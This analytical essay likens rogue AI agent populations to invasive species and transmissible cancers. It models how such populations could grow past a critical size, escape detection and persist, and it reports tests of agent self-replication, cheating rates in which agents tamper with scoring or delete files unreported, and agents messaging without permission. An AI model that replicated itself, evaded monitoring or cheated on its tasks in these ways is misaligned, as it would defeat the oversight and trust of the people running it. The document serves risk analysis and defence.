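Nunney explains both patterns by natural selection. When a species evolves a larger body, more of its members die of cancer before they finish breeding. An inherited change that prevents some of these deaths tends to spread, because the animals that carry it leave more offspring. Tall and short people share a gene pool, so tall people have no better protection to make up for their extra cells.

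Selection does not eliminate the risk of cancer. It can act against a cancer only if the cancer reduces the average number of offspring by a fraction larger than about 1/(2N), where N is the effective population size, roughly the number of animals that breed. With 10,000 breeding animals, selection has little effect on a cancer so rare that it reduces the average number of offspring by less than 1 in 20,000. Selection also has little effect on cancers that strike after breeding age, because they barely reduce the number of offspring. This fits the pattern in humans, who get most cancers late in life.

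Another possible explanation is that the cells of large animals use energy more slowly, and so might divide and mutate more slowly. Nunney tested this in the 2020 paper. Energy use per cell falls roughly as body mass to the power of 0.3, but lifespan rises by about the same power. A large animal's cell would therefore collect as many mutations over a lifetime as a small animal's, so total risk would still rise with the number of cells. If the explanation were right, large dogs and tall people would also have no more risk of most cancers than small ones, but their risk is higher.

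Nunney then calculated what would keep colorectal cancer at 1% if a mouse grew to human size and lifespan, with no change in how fast its cells divide. The mutation rate would have to fall almost 600-fold, or the immune system would have to miss only 1 in 140 million cancer cells. Both are far beyond anything biologists have observed. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* cites evidence that the number of mutations in body cells varies only about threefold across mammals, while body mass varies 40,000-fold.

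The explanation that fits best is that large animals have extra genetic controls, each of which a cell must lose before it can become cancerous. Adding one control that a cell has a 1% chance of losing during the animal's life cuts p a hundredfold, if the other stages are unchanged. In the laboratory, human connective-tissue cells need more mutations than mouse cells to become cancerous. Elephants have about 20 copies of the protective gene TP53. Rodent species that weigh more than 10 kg suppress telomerase, an enzyme that would otherwise let their cells keep dividing.

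The evidence that such differences explain cancer rates across many species is less consistent. *Variable Gene Copy Number in Cancer-Related Pathways Is Associated With Cancer Prevalence* reports a link between cancer rates in mammals and the number of copies they have of cancer-related genes. Compton's team exposed cells from 15 species to radiation and a chemotherapy drug, and found no clear relation between the cells' responses and the species' cancer rates. But in the nine species for which the team had mutation rates, higher rates were associated with more tumours.

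Butler and colleagues found better support for selection when they used family trees of species to estimate how much each lineage's body size had changed. Among birds and mammals of the same size today, those whose lineages had changed more had less cancer. The team estimates that rapid size evolution was associated with a 56% reduction in cancer for the Asian elephant, compared with 12% for a fruit bat. We would expect this pattern if growing larger had favoured animals with better control over their cells.

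But Wensink (2016), in *Size, longevity and cancer*, argues that the paradox is circular, because animals are large and long-lived only because they resist cancer. Lineages that could not control their cells well enough presumably stayed small or died out, and zoos have no records of them. The surviving large species show that a huge number of cells can go with a very low p, but not that p will fall whenever the number of cells rises.

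The improvement also took many generations. The 2012 paper explains that cancer cells can evolve within a single body, while the body can't and has to rely on defences it inherited. Those defences spread because animals without them died of cancer and left fewer offspring. Breeders created most modern dog breeds within the last few centuries, which was probably too little time for the largest dogs to evolve better protection. The number of running AI agents can grow even faster, so developers will need a quicker way to lower p if it is to fall as that number grows.

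## Case reports: what the rare successes did

Case reports, which follow a single invader or cancer in detail, show how much harm one success can do, which success rates leave out.

### The brown tree snake

The brown tree snake reached the Pacific island of Guam in the 1940s or early 1950s, probably hidden in a ship's cargo. In *Testing for multiple invasion routes and source populations*, Richmond, Wood and colleagues (2014) used genetic data to show that fewer than ten snakes could have founded the population. There may have been only one founder, a pregnant female, according to *Inferring the absence of an incipient population during a rapid response*.

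The snakes had so few founders that they became badly inbred. Osborne, Foote and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic structural variation rescues a classic biological invader from a population bottleneck*, sequenced the DNA of nine of them. On average, about half of a snake's genome lay in long stretches where the copies from its two parents were nearly identical, a level comparable to threatened species. The team thinks that large changes to the DNA, such as missing or inserted sections, kept some useful variety in genes for immunity and smell. That variety could explain why the snakes thrived, but finding it doesn't prove that it helped.

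People first saw the snakes inland from the port in the early 1950s. By 1968 they had probably reached every part of the island, according to the US Geological Survey's *Brown treesnake (Boiga irregularis) fact sheet for Pacific Island residents and travelers*. *Biology and Impacts of Pacific Island Invasive Species. 2. Boiga irregularis* (Rodda and Savidge 2007) reports that hardly anyone, including professionals, recognised the problem during those two decades.

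Guam lost 13 of its 22 native breeding birds, including 10 of its 12 forest species. Losing the birds also affected the forest. *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption* reports that about 70% of the native tree species in the main type of forest rely mostly on birds to spread their seeds. The snakes also cause power cuts, kill poultry and pets, and have dangerously bitten young children. The US government spends several million dollars a year inspecting cargo leaving Guam to keep the snakes from reaching other islands.

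Nobody has managed to remove the snakes from Guam. Researchers there have a fenced plot of 5 hectares, about a ten-thousandth of the island, which snakes can neither enter nor leave. *Demographic responses to experimental manipulation of an enclosed population* (Kissel, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which removing the adults and the larger young snakes from the plot held back the population's growth for less than a year. The snakes had been short of prey, so those that remained presumably had more to eat.

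In *Adaptive resource management*, Nafus, Reyes and colleagues (2024) describe trying to remove every snake from the same kind of enclosure. They dropped poisoned bait from the air, set traps with live mice and birds as lures, and caught snakes by hand. Each new method removed some snakes that had avoided the earlier ones, but a few always remained. Birds still began to respond, so removing most of the snakes may be worthwhile even when a team can't remove them all.

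The last snakes are also the hardest to find. *Designing biosurveillance using target analysis for a cryptic invasive species* (Nafus, Viernes and colleagues, 2026) found that searchers were less likely to detect snakes where there were fewer of them, so it takes much more searching to be confident that none are left. The last copies of a rogue AI could be hard to find too, because there would be few of them and earlier methods would have missed them. But identical copies might share some signature that defenders could search for.

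### A clone that needs one founder

Female marbled crayfish produce genetically identical daughters from unfertilised eggs, so a single animal from an aquarium can found a population. Their closest relative, a crayfish from Florida, reproduces sexually. *Ecological plasticity and commercial impact of invasive marbled crayfish populations in Madagascar* traces the first record of the marbled crayfish to the German aquarium trade in 1995.

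The marbled crayfish reached Madagascar around 2005, and three years later it was widely known around the capital. It now occupies more than 100,000 square kilometres there, an area about the size of Iceland, according to *Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation in Animals and Its Role in Invasiveness*. *Procambarus virginalis Lyko, 2017* (2024) lists 17 countries with established populations, including the Netherlands and Japan. *Phylogeographic reconstruction of the marbled crayfish origin* describes the world population as essentially one clone, with very few genetic differences between places.

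Biologists would normally expect a species with so little genetic variety to struggle in new conditions. *Rapid Epigenetic Adaptation* suggests that the crayfish adapts through chemical marks on its DNA, which can change how its genes work without changing the genes themselves. Whatever the mechanism, the crayfish shows that identical copies can do well in very different places, so copies of one AI model might also be able to spread through more than one kind of computer system. The copies' similarity might still be a weakness, since a disease that kills one marbled crayfish could probably kill most of the others.

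The crayfish is a clearer example of rapid spread than of great harm. People in Madagascar increasingly eat it for protein. *The impacts of biological invasions* (Haubrock, Everts and colleagues, 2026) describes many other invaders that have both harms and benefits. Two species of spinefoot, a kind of fish, have stripped Mediterranean reefs of algae, down to bare rock, but they also bring in more money than any other catch in Cyprus.

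### Rats on Anacapa

People sometimes get rid of a harmful invader. Ship rats had long eaten the eggs of seabirds on Anacapa, a group of three small islands off California. In 2001 and 2002, a team dropped poisoned bait on the islands from the air, and the rats disappeared.

The poison could also have killed the native deer mice, which live nowhere else. *Lessons Learned for Pre-Emptive Capture Management as a Tool for Wildlife Conservation* describes how the team avoided this. They treated the islands in different years, so there was always a wild population of mice somewhere. Before the first drop, they caught 185 mice on East Anacapa and kept them for five months, and 174 survived to be released. They also moved birds of prey away and, to protect seed-eating birds, used bait stations instead of air-dropped bait on 15 hectares.

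The islands cover only about 3 square kilometres, compared with Guam's 541, and rats readily eat bait. Even so, a method that misses a few animals can fail. *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population* reports that the team decided against live traps partly because trapping would have worked only if no rat was wary of traps.

### A few species do most of the damage

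IPBES estimates that biological invasions cost the world more than $423 billion in 2019. It also found that invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions of plants and animals, and were the only cause of 16%. The other extinctions they contributed to had more than one cause, so some of those species might have died out even without the invaders.

Dividing the cost among the 3,500 or so species with documented harm gives about $120 million each per year, but few species are near that average. IPBES attributes more than 1,200 local extinctions to 218 invasive species, about 6% of the harmful ones and 0.6% of all established ones. Costs are similarly concentrated in InvaCost, a database of published cost estimates, where a few groups such as mosquitoes and rats account for a large part of the recorded total. Some of that concentration comes from uneven research, because most invaders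 have no cost estimate. But *Biological Invasions* also describes many established species as having little effect beyond adding to the local species count.

This makes average harm hard to estimate from a short record. Suppose one success in 200 does a thousand times as much harm as each of the others. These rare cases would account for about five-sixths of all the harm, but a record of 50 successes would have a 78% chance of including none of them. Even if the first 50 rogue AI agents to get loose were all nuisances, we would still know little about the average harm.

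### Cancers that outlived their hosts

A cancer almost always dies with the animal it arose in, but in a transmissible cancer, living cancer cells pass from one animal to another and keep growing. All the tumours in such a lineage descend from the cells of one animal, which may have died long ago.

Weinandt, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Atlantic to Pacific*, count one contagious cancer lineage in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and at least ten in bivalves, the group that includes clams and mussels. In July 2026, researchers at the University of Vermont and their colleagues reported the first in a fish, a skin cancer of the brown bullhead catfish, which brings the total to at least 14. *Approaches and methods to study wildlife cancer* (2024) counted 11 in bivalves, which would make the total 15.

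| Host | Known lineages | How the cells spread | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 1 | Physical contact, mainly mating | Rarely fatal today |
| Tasmanian devils | 2 | Biting | The first has killed most of the wild population |
| Clams, mussels and other bivalves | 10 or 11 | Probably through seawater | Up to 90% of clams infected in some outbreaks |
| Brown bullhead catfish | 1 | Unknown | About 30% of the fish in one lake affected |

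If 1 in 5 people gets cancer, about 1.6 billion of the people alive today will be diagnosed with it at some point. Yet no human cancer is known to have spread through a population. Elizabeth Murchison, a geneticist who studies transmissible cancers, told Science Media Centre Spain that the rare cases of transmission between people almost never go beyond the second person (*A transmissible melanoma-type cancer has been discovered in fish*, 2026). Most of these cases involve organ transplants or pregnancy. A healthy immune system normally destroys cells from another person's body, but transplant patients take drugs that suppress it.

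The odds are much higher for devils. Both of their transmissible cancers arose within about 30 years, when the species never numbered more than about 53,000. Even if 50,000 devils had been replaced every two years, fewer than a million would have lived in that time. That two lineages arose among so few devils, and none among billions of people, suggests that devils are unusually vulnerable. An average for all animals would be a poor guide to either species.

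### What the devil tumours did

The first devil tumour probably arose in a female between 1982 and 1991, according to Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025) in *The devil in more detail*. A photographer took the first known pictures of it in 1996. The tumours grow on the face and mouth, and devils pass on the cells when they bite each other during fights and mating. The cells largely avoid the immune system by hiding the molecules that would mark them as foreign. Nearly every infected devil dies.

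*Quantifying 25 years of disease-caused declines in Tasmanian devil populations* (Cunningham, Comte and colleagues, 2021) combines trapping records with 35 years of roadside spotlight counts. It estimates that the wild population fell from 53,000 in 1996 to 16,900 in 2020, by which time the disease had reached more than 90% of the devils' range. Australian Geographic (2026) reports a current population of about 15,000 and a forecast that it will level off at about 12,000 around 2030.

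Attempts to stop the disease mostly failed. On one peninsula, researchers removed infected devils for about three years, but this made no difference to the disease's spread. A vaccine that had looked promising in captivity did not protect devils in the wild. To save the species from the cancer, conservationists also introduced captive-bred devils to Maria Island, which had neither the disease nor native devils. Within four years, the devils had wiped out the island's colonies of little penguins and short-tailed shearwaters.

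The disease has not eliminated any local population, and some devils now survive with tumours or have tumours that shrink. The ecologist Menna Jones, who has studied the disease since its early years, thinks the devils are out of danger. Storfer and colleagues, who include Jones, agree that extinction is unlikely, though they don't expect a full recovery. But in the two simulation models they describe, devils died out within 50 generations in about a fifth to a quarter of runs.

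Researchers also disagree about whether the epidemic has settled down. A 2020 study concluded that each infected devil now infects only about one other, down from about 3.5 at the peak. *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism* (Stammnitz, Gori and Murchison, 2024) argues that errors in identifying mutations undermine that result. Storfer and colleagues accept that the study overestimated the mutation rate but say the main result holds after a reanalysis. The population counts, which don't depend on this dispute, show a slower decline.

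The second tumour arose in a male devil between 2009 and 2012 and has stayed mostly in one part of southern Tasmania. The University of Tasmania, in *Tasmanian devils showing signs of coexistence with second cancer* (2026), reports that the tumour is spreading more slowly than researchers had feared and that the affected populations are stable.

### New outbreaks of old cancers

Other hosts have adapted to their cancers too. The dog tumour is between 4,000 and 11,000 years old, and most dogs now resist it. The clam cancer once caused severe losses on the east coast of North America, but only about 1% to 5% of soft-shell clams there now have it, and in about half of those the disease doesn't progress.

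That resistance doesn't protect clams elsewhere. In 2022, Weinandt and colleagues found the east coast cancer on the west coast, at Triangle Cove in Puget Sound, where 45% of the clams they tested were infected. Two years later the figure was 81%, and at a second site it had risen from 13% to 77%. Another lineage, described in *A single clonal lineage of transmissible cancer*, has crossed oceans and now infects one mussel species in South America and another in Europe, although it probably arose in a third. These cancers have themselves become introduced species, and a rogue AI that one company had learned to contain could likewise do much more damage somewhere without the same defences.

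### Losing a part and losing the whole

Ecosystems have survived the establishment of more than 37,000 introduced species. Some losses were severe and permanent, as on Guam, but the island still has forests. A cancer, by contrast, can kill the body it depends on, and roughly four in ten Americans who get cancer die of it.

The body is vulnerable because all its cells depend on a few organs. A tumour that blocks the lungs also kills healthy cells in the feet. Devils on one peninsula don't depend on those on another to survive, so a cancer that kills nearly every devil it infects has not wiped out the species. The survivors can also breed and pass on whatever resistance they have. How much harm a rogue AI could do would depend partly on how many essential services relied on the same few systems.

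### The cases nobody reports

Case reports, like species lists, leave out most failures, so they can't provide a success rate. Brown tree snakes are a partial exception. People have caught or credibly sighted stowaways from Guam on other islands, in North America and as far away as Spain. Nearly all of these snakes failed to establish a population, and we know about them largely because the disaster on Guam led people to look for them.

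Case reports also make the typical success look more harmful than it is, because researchers study the worst invaders most. Mild successes can go unnoticed for a long time. The catfish researchers note that a black growth Henry David Thoreau described on a Massachusetts catfish in 1852 may have been the same cancer. They suspect that transmissible cancers seem rare partly because few people look for them.

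The record may also leave out the worst cases. A transmissible cancer that wiped out its host species would have died with it, probably without leaving a trace biologists could find today. The known lineages all have living hosts, so they can't show how often such a cancer drives its host extinct. Similarly, past AI incidents can't show how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that nobody would survive to report.

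## Mathematical models of AI populations

Nobody has observed a large population of rogue AIs, so researchers have to use theory to work out what would make one grow. Crawley and Tanaka approach this as ecologists would. A population of AI agents grows if it gains members faster than it loses them. It gains a member when its agents start a new agent or recruit one already running. It loses a member when an agent runs out of computing budget, loses access to its computer, or is caught and shut down.

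### Agents that work alone

The model divides time into intervals, each as long as one attempt to add agents takes. In the simplest version, every agent makes its own attempt in each interval and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ (kappa) agents on average. Over the same interval, the population loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members. A population of N agents therefore expects to gain κqN and lose μN, a net change of

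N(κq − μ)

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. Suppose a success adds two agents on average and the population loses a fifth of its members per interval. The break-even success rate is then 10%. If each agent succeeds 9% of the time, 100 agents gain 18 and lose 20, while 10,000 agents gain 1,800 and lose 2,000. Both populations shrink by 2% per interval, so starting with more agents doesn't prevent the decline.

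The birth-death model of animal founders has a similar condition, since a founder's line can last only if births outnumber deaths.

### Agents that work together

In the second version, all N agents collaborate on one attempt per interval, which succeeds with probability p(N). This is the chance that a joint attempt adds agents, not that a single unit reaches a harmful outcome. If the attempt succeeds, the population gains κN agents, so κ now means the number added per existing member. The expected change is N[κp(N) − μ], so the population grows on average if p(N) exceeds μ/κ.

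Crawley and Tanaka work out how p(N) depends on N by treating an attempt as a search through branching choices, only some of which lead to success. They assume that searching one level deeper multiplies the work by a fixed factor B, that each extra level removes the same proportion of the remaining failures, at a rate ρ (rho), and that N agents do N times as much useful work as one.

Let p_ref be the success rate of a group of a tested size, N_ref. Searching x levels deeper multiplies the chance of failure by e^(−ρx), and a group of N agents can afford to search ln(N/N_ref)/ln B levels deeper than the tested group. Its chance of success is therefore

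p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

where β (beta) equals ρ/ln B. Crawley and Tanaka call β the collaboration gain, because it sets how quickly failures become rarer as the group grows. Setting p(N) equal to the break-even rate μ/κ gives the critical population, above which the population grows and below which it shrinks:

N_crit = N_ref [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

This is a strong Allee effect, like the one in animals that do badly in small groups.

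In the example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the population needs a 20% success rate to break even, and β is 0.035. The critical population is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463. The table shows the gains and losses if κ is 0.5 and μ is 10%. Many other combinations also give a break-even rate of 20%.

| Agents | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected gain per interval | Expected loss per interval |
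|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 16% | 7.8 | 10 |
| 463 | 20% | 46 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 22% | 111 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 28% | 1,408 | 1,000 |

The agents are equally capable in every row. Even with 10,000 agents, more than 70% of attempts fail, but the population still grows by about 4% per interval.

### What tests on small groups would miss

A company that tested groups of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these agents would correctly find that the group shrinks each time. If it assumed that larger groups would also shrink, it would be wrong about any group of more than 463. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI's published results for groups on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, although OpenAI has run 10,000 at once.

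Testing groups of several sizes would help, because the success rate rises by about two percentage points each time the group doubles. The paper recommends that companies increase group sizes gradually in controlled environments, measure how the success rate changes, and repeat the estimate for each new generation of models. With better models, a population needs fewer agents to grow. If 16 agents succeeded 15% of the time instead of 10%, the critical population would drop from 463 to about 90.

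The estimate would still be rough. If a company gave a group of 16 agents 100 trials and saw ten successes, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even if the company knew β and the break-even rate exactly, the critical population could be anywhere from about 30 to 2,200.

A critical population also protects against some kinds of defection. If agents go rogue one at a time, each starts far below the threshold, and any group it forms will probably disappear. To pass the threshold, several hundred have to go rogue together and cooperate, which is very unlikely without a shared cause, such as a flaw in the model they all run on. The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 shows that large groups can start communicating without permission.

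### If larger groups are easier to detect

The model assumes that a population loses the same fraction of its members in each interval, regardless of its size. But a thousand agents use more computing power than ten and leave more traces, so defenders may catch a larger share of them. Crawley and Tanaka mention this possibility but don't calculate its effect.

We can calculate it by changing the example above so that the loss rate rises by a fixed amount each time the population doubles. As before, κ is 0.5 and a group of 16 loses 10% of its members per interval.

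| Rise in the loss rate per doubling | Loss rate at 1,024 agents | Critical population |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 463 |
| 0.25 percentage points | 11.5% | About 1,500 |
| 0.5 percentage points | 13% | About 30,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 16% | None: every population shrinks |

Small changes in detection have large effects in this example because collaboration helps so little. Each doubling of the population raises the success rate by about two percentage points, which adds about one percentage point of growth when κ is 0.5. If the loss rate rises by as much, the population never catches up. With a larger β, defenders would have to improve much faster as the population grew.

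Defenders can also raise the threshold by removing a larger share of agents at every population size. If the population lost 15% per interval instead of 10%, the break-even rate would be 30% and the critical population about 21,000.

Detection may not remove a steady share of the agents, however. If all the copies share a recognisable signature, defenders might find none for months and then remove nearly all of them in a day. A model that used an average loss rate would obscure how much harm the agents do before that day, which is the most important question.

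### Scarcity, teamwork and luck

The model also assumes that computing power never runs short. In reality, each success would add fewer agents as the available computers filled up. If κ starts at 0.5 and falls steadily to zero as the population approaches a million, the critical population barely changes, but growth stops at about 460,000. If there were room for only 1,000 agents, the population in the example could never grow. Scarcity therefore always limits the population's size, but it prevents growth from starting only if that limit is close to the critical population.

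The assumption that N agents do N times the useful work is more doubtful. Agents can repeat each other's searches or spend their time coordinating. The futurist Ramez Naam is sceptical that large swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains in ability (Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*). Crawley and Tanaka tried three alternatives, keeping the other numbers in their example the same:

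| How useful work changes with the number of agents | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| In proportion (the main model) | Above 463 |
| More slowly, as N^0.72 | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off because of a bottleneck | Above about 550 |
| Peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls because of congestion | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

If work levels off and β is below about 0.026, no population grows. With congestion, the threshold is about 0.033, only slightly below the 0.035 in the example. But congestion wouldn't stop growth if the agents could avoid it, for instance by splitting into separate groups.

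Luck matters too, because the growth equation describes an average. At 463 agents, with κ at 0.5 and μ at 10%, the population grows by 40% in the one interval out of five when its joint attempt succeeds, and shrinks by 10% in the other four. These changes average out to zero, but a population with one success and four failures ends up about 8% smaller. A few populations with several early successes keep the average up. A typical population breaks even only at a success rate of about 24%, which takes about 1,900 agents. The gap between 463 and 1,900 agents is smaller if each success adds fewer agents.

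*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives an example of the same effect, in which defenders suppress a population at random. At one size, the population grows by 40% in a generation with probability 0.6 and shrinks by 44% with probability 0.4. Its average growth is 6.4% per generation, but if those odds stayed the same, it would typically shrink by about 3% per generation. Random suppression can therefore contain many populations that would grow on average, although a few will escape.

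### Numbers that nobody has measured

Crawley and Tanaka chose the values in their example to illustrate the model. Nobody has measured κ, μ, β or the success rate for a real population of agents trying to add members. The closest evidence on β comes from OpenAI's tests of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to these results at five settings for how much the agents reason, and found values of β from 0.025 to 0.069. With those values, the critical population in the example ranges from about 1,800 down to about 90.

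Each fit uses only three group sizes, and many other curves would fit the same points but give very different predictions for 1,000 agents. On a test of difficult web searches, β was between 0.11 and 0.33, so it also depends heavily on the task. Crawley and Tanaka cite one study with up to 1,024 agents, in which success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, as their formula predicts over a limited range. But the task in that study was to reproduce software, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents could add members to a population that people were trying to shut down.

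The model is therefore good evidence that a threshold could exist, but it provides no evidence that current agents are near one. Crawley and Tanaka say this too.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. It presents them as illustrations of a method that could inform AI policy.

### How the threat model has changed

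The idea of a self-sustaining AI population predates these equations. In July 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a threat model called autonomous replication and adaptation. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes its three parts, in which an agent acquires resources, copies itself, and adapts to new problems in the wild. METR did not require the agent to steal its own weights or escape from its developer, since someone could release it deliberately. In 2024 METR returned to the subject under the name rogue replication.

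Anthropic adapted the 2023 threat model to ask whether an AI could gather resources and survive "in the absence of human intervention to stop the model". In Crawley and Tanaka's terms, a test like that measures how fast a population could gain members but leaves out most of its losses. An AI could pass it and still belong to a population that shrinks in the real world.

By May 2026 AI models could do much more. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports experiments in which publicly available models completed the whole process of copying themselves to other computers. Anyone can download such a model, so a person who wanted to release one would not need to steal it. According to the study, a rogue version of a leading company's best model would also have to get its weights out or recreate them, and it might need specialised equipment and much more hardware to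 run.

METR also studied agents inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information in February and March 2026. According to a Meetup notice for a talk by METR researcher Thomas Broadley, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have avoided detection indefinitely. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that companies train models to be very aggressive about appearing to solve their tasks, which gives the models a motive to take extra computing power.

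If METR is right, AI populations inside these companies could gain members in early 2026, but people would eventually have found and removed them. METR does not say how long that would have taken, and its assessment covers company systems, where staff can look at logs and switch off machines. Agents on strangers' computers might last longer, and models have improved since March.

At least one forecast of rogue AI numbers was too high. The Rogue Replication Timeline, an unofficial variation on the scenario *AI 2027*, put the number of rogue AIs worldwide at about 100,000 by November 2026 and about a million by early 2027. Its author expected a lack of computing power to stop growth at a few million. By early December 2026, nobody had reported a rogue population anywhere near 100,000. This is weak evidence about whether a threshold exists, because most of the rogue AIs in the scenario begin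 with money and instructions from people who release them on purpose, and so don't need to cross a threshold unaided. Few people may have released such agents, or defenders may have removed them quickly.

### Whether single failures predict the failure of many

In the version of the model without collaboration, the failure of a small group predicts the failure of a large one. If the success rate of lone agents is below break-even, a population of any size will shrink. With collaboration, a small group's failure doesn't establish whether a large one would fail.

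Cadotte adds a case in which the rogue population lasts even though every rogue line dies out. Suppose five agents escape from a company every week, and those already outside decline by 10% a week. The number outside settles at 5/0.10, or 50. If the company runs 10% more agents each week and the same share escapes, the number outside eventually grows by 10% a week too. Similarly, stowaway snakes from Guam keep turning up on other islands. Removing escaped agents faster lowers the number outside, but only stopping the escapes would bring it to zero.

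Two different groups can also keep each other from dying out, for example if one is good at getting computing power and the other at getting access. In Cadotte's model, each group alone shrinks by a quarter per generation, and each reproduces faster when the other is larger. If one unit of population in the model stands for 100 agents, a lone group of 100 falls to about one agent after 15 generations. Two such groups together grow from 200 to about 12,800. But if both start with 25 or fewer, both die out. A company would therefore miss the growth if it tested each group separately or tested them together in small numbers.

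| Model | Alone or in small groups | In large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | Shrink | Shrink at the same rate |
| Collaboration (Crawley and Tanaka) | Shrink | Grow above the critical population |
| Repeated escapes (Cadotte) | Each line dies out | Last as long as escapes continue |
| Two groups that help each other (Cadotte) | Shrink | Grow if both groups start large enough |

Cadotte shows that if some variants of an agent break the rules more often and also reproduce faster, they become more common, so the average rate of rule-breaking rises even though no variant's behaviour changes. A test of the first generation would then underestimate the later risk.

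*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, 2026) proves that if each agent with the power to do harm passes that power to more than one other on average, the overall risk in an unlimited population doesn't fall to zero, however small each agent's own risk becomes. *Indirect tipping* (Baronchelli, 2026) examines a threshold that doesn't involve growth. In experiments with groups of AI agents, a large enough committed minority could change the whole group's behaviour, and it sometimes needed fewer members if it first moved the group to an intermediate behaviour. A lone agent's failure to persuade the others therefore wouldn't show that a larger minority would fail.

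A population of AI agents can also do harm while it is shrinking. In the worked example, a group of 16 agents is well below the critical population, but would take about a dozen intervals to shrink to eight. If an interval lasted a week, the group would have about three months to do something that people could not undo.

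## Tests and incidents: the rates seen in AI agents

To do lasting damage on its own, an AI agent has to break a rule, get outside the computers it is allowed to use, keep itself running there, and then cause harm that people can't easily repair. These steps roughly match the stages that an introduced species or a cancer cell goes through. Researchers have plenty of data on how often agents break rules in tests, a few counts of agents that got outside their permitted computers, and very little data on the later steps.

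| Step for an AI agent | Nearest biological step | What people have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule | A cell gains a mutation linked to cancer | Rates for at least 20 models, in tests |
| Gets outside its permitted environment | A species escapes into the wild | Counts from a few incidents during security tests |
| Keeps itself running there | A species establishes | Laboratory tests of copying, but no rate in the real world |
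| Does serious, lasting harm | An invader becomes a pest, or a cancer kills | No rate |

### How often agents cheat

The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, for each of 20 models. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

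| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and the two Google models differ by a factor of eight. A single rate for "AI agents" would therefore be of little use, as would a single rate for "species". The lowest figures are also uncertain. Each model gets at least 125 runs (25 scenarios with five repeats), so 0.8% may represent only one or a few cases. The figures are averages, so a model with a low rate could still cheat nearly every time in one scenario.

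Even the lowest rate, 0.8%, is very high by the standards of cell biology. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tasks a day would see about 8,000 cases of cheating daily, so breaking a rule is not the rare step in a rogue AI's success.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, counted cheating by AI agents in its cybersecurity tests. AISI classes an agent as cheating if the agent goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules prohibit. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports the results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the automated monitor that counted the cases may have missed some.

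People disagree about how much this kind of cheating matters. Cawley (2026) states the pessimistic view in the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence for it comes from an Anthropic study from August 2026, cited in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. But an agent that fudges a test score, like most mutant cells in healthy tissue, may never do anything worse. Researchers would have to follow cheating agents past the point where these tests stop to learn what share go further.

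### Copying themselves in the laboratory

To keep running after its operators decide to shut it down, an AI agent usually has to copy itself to another machine. *RepliBench* (2025), a set of tests from AISI, divides this into getting resources, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on a new computer, and staying there. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in 9 of the 20 groups.

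If tries are independent, an agent with a 6.7% chance of success per try has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. An agent that gets only one try before someone notices would have just the 6.7% chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other models could copy weights past simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* tested 32 systems in 2025 and found that 11 could copy themselves. These systems were already running on a computer that held their weights, and nobody was trying to stop them. In the May 2026 experiments, publicly available models broke into other computers and copied themselves there, but researchers had set up those computers as targets.

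All these tests resemble releasing beetles onto potted plants that someone waters every day. They show that a copy can get started in good conditions, but they can't give a rate for the step that corresponds to establishment.

### From a small test to a billion queries

Jones and colleagues predict rare failures from a small test, and their forecasts were usually within a factor of ten of the truth. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model will respond with the harmful behaviour. This probability can be far too small to measure by repeating the query, but for a particular harmful answer, researchers can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of text.

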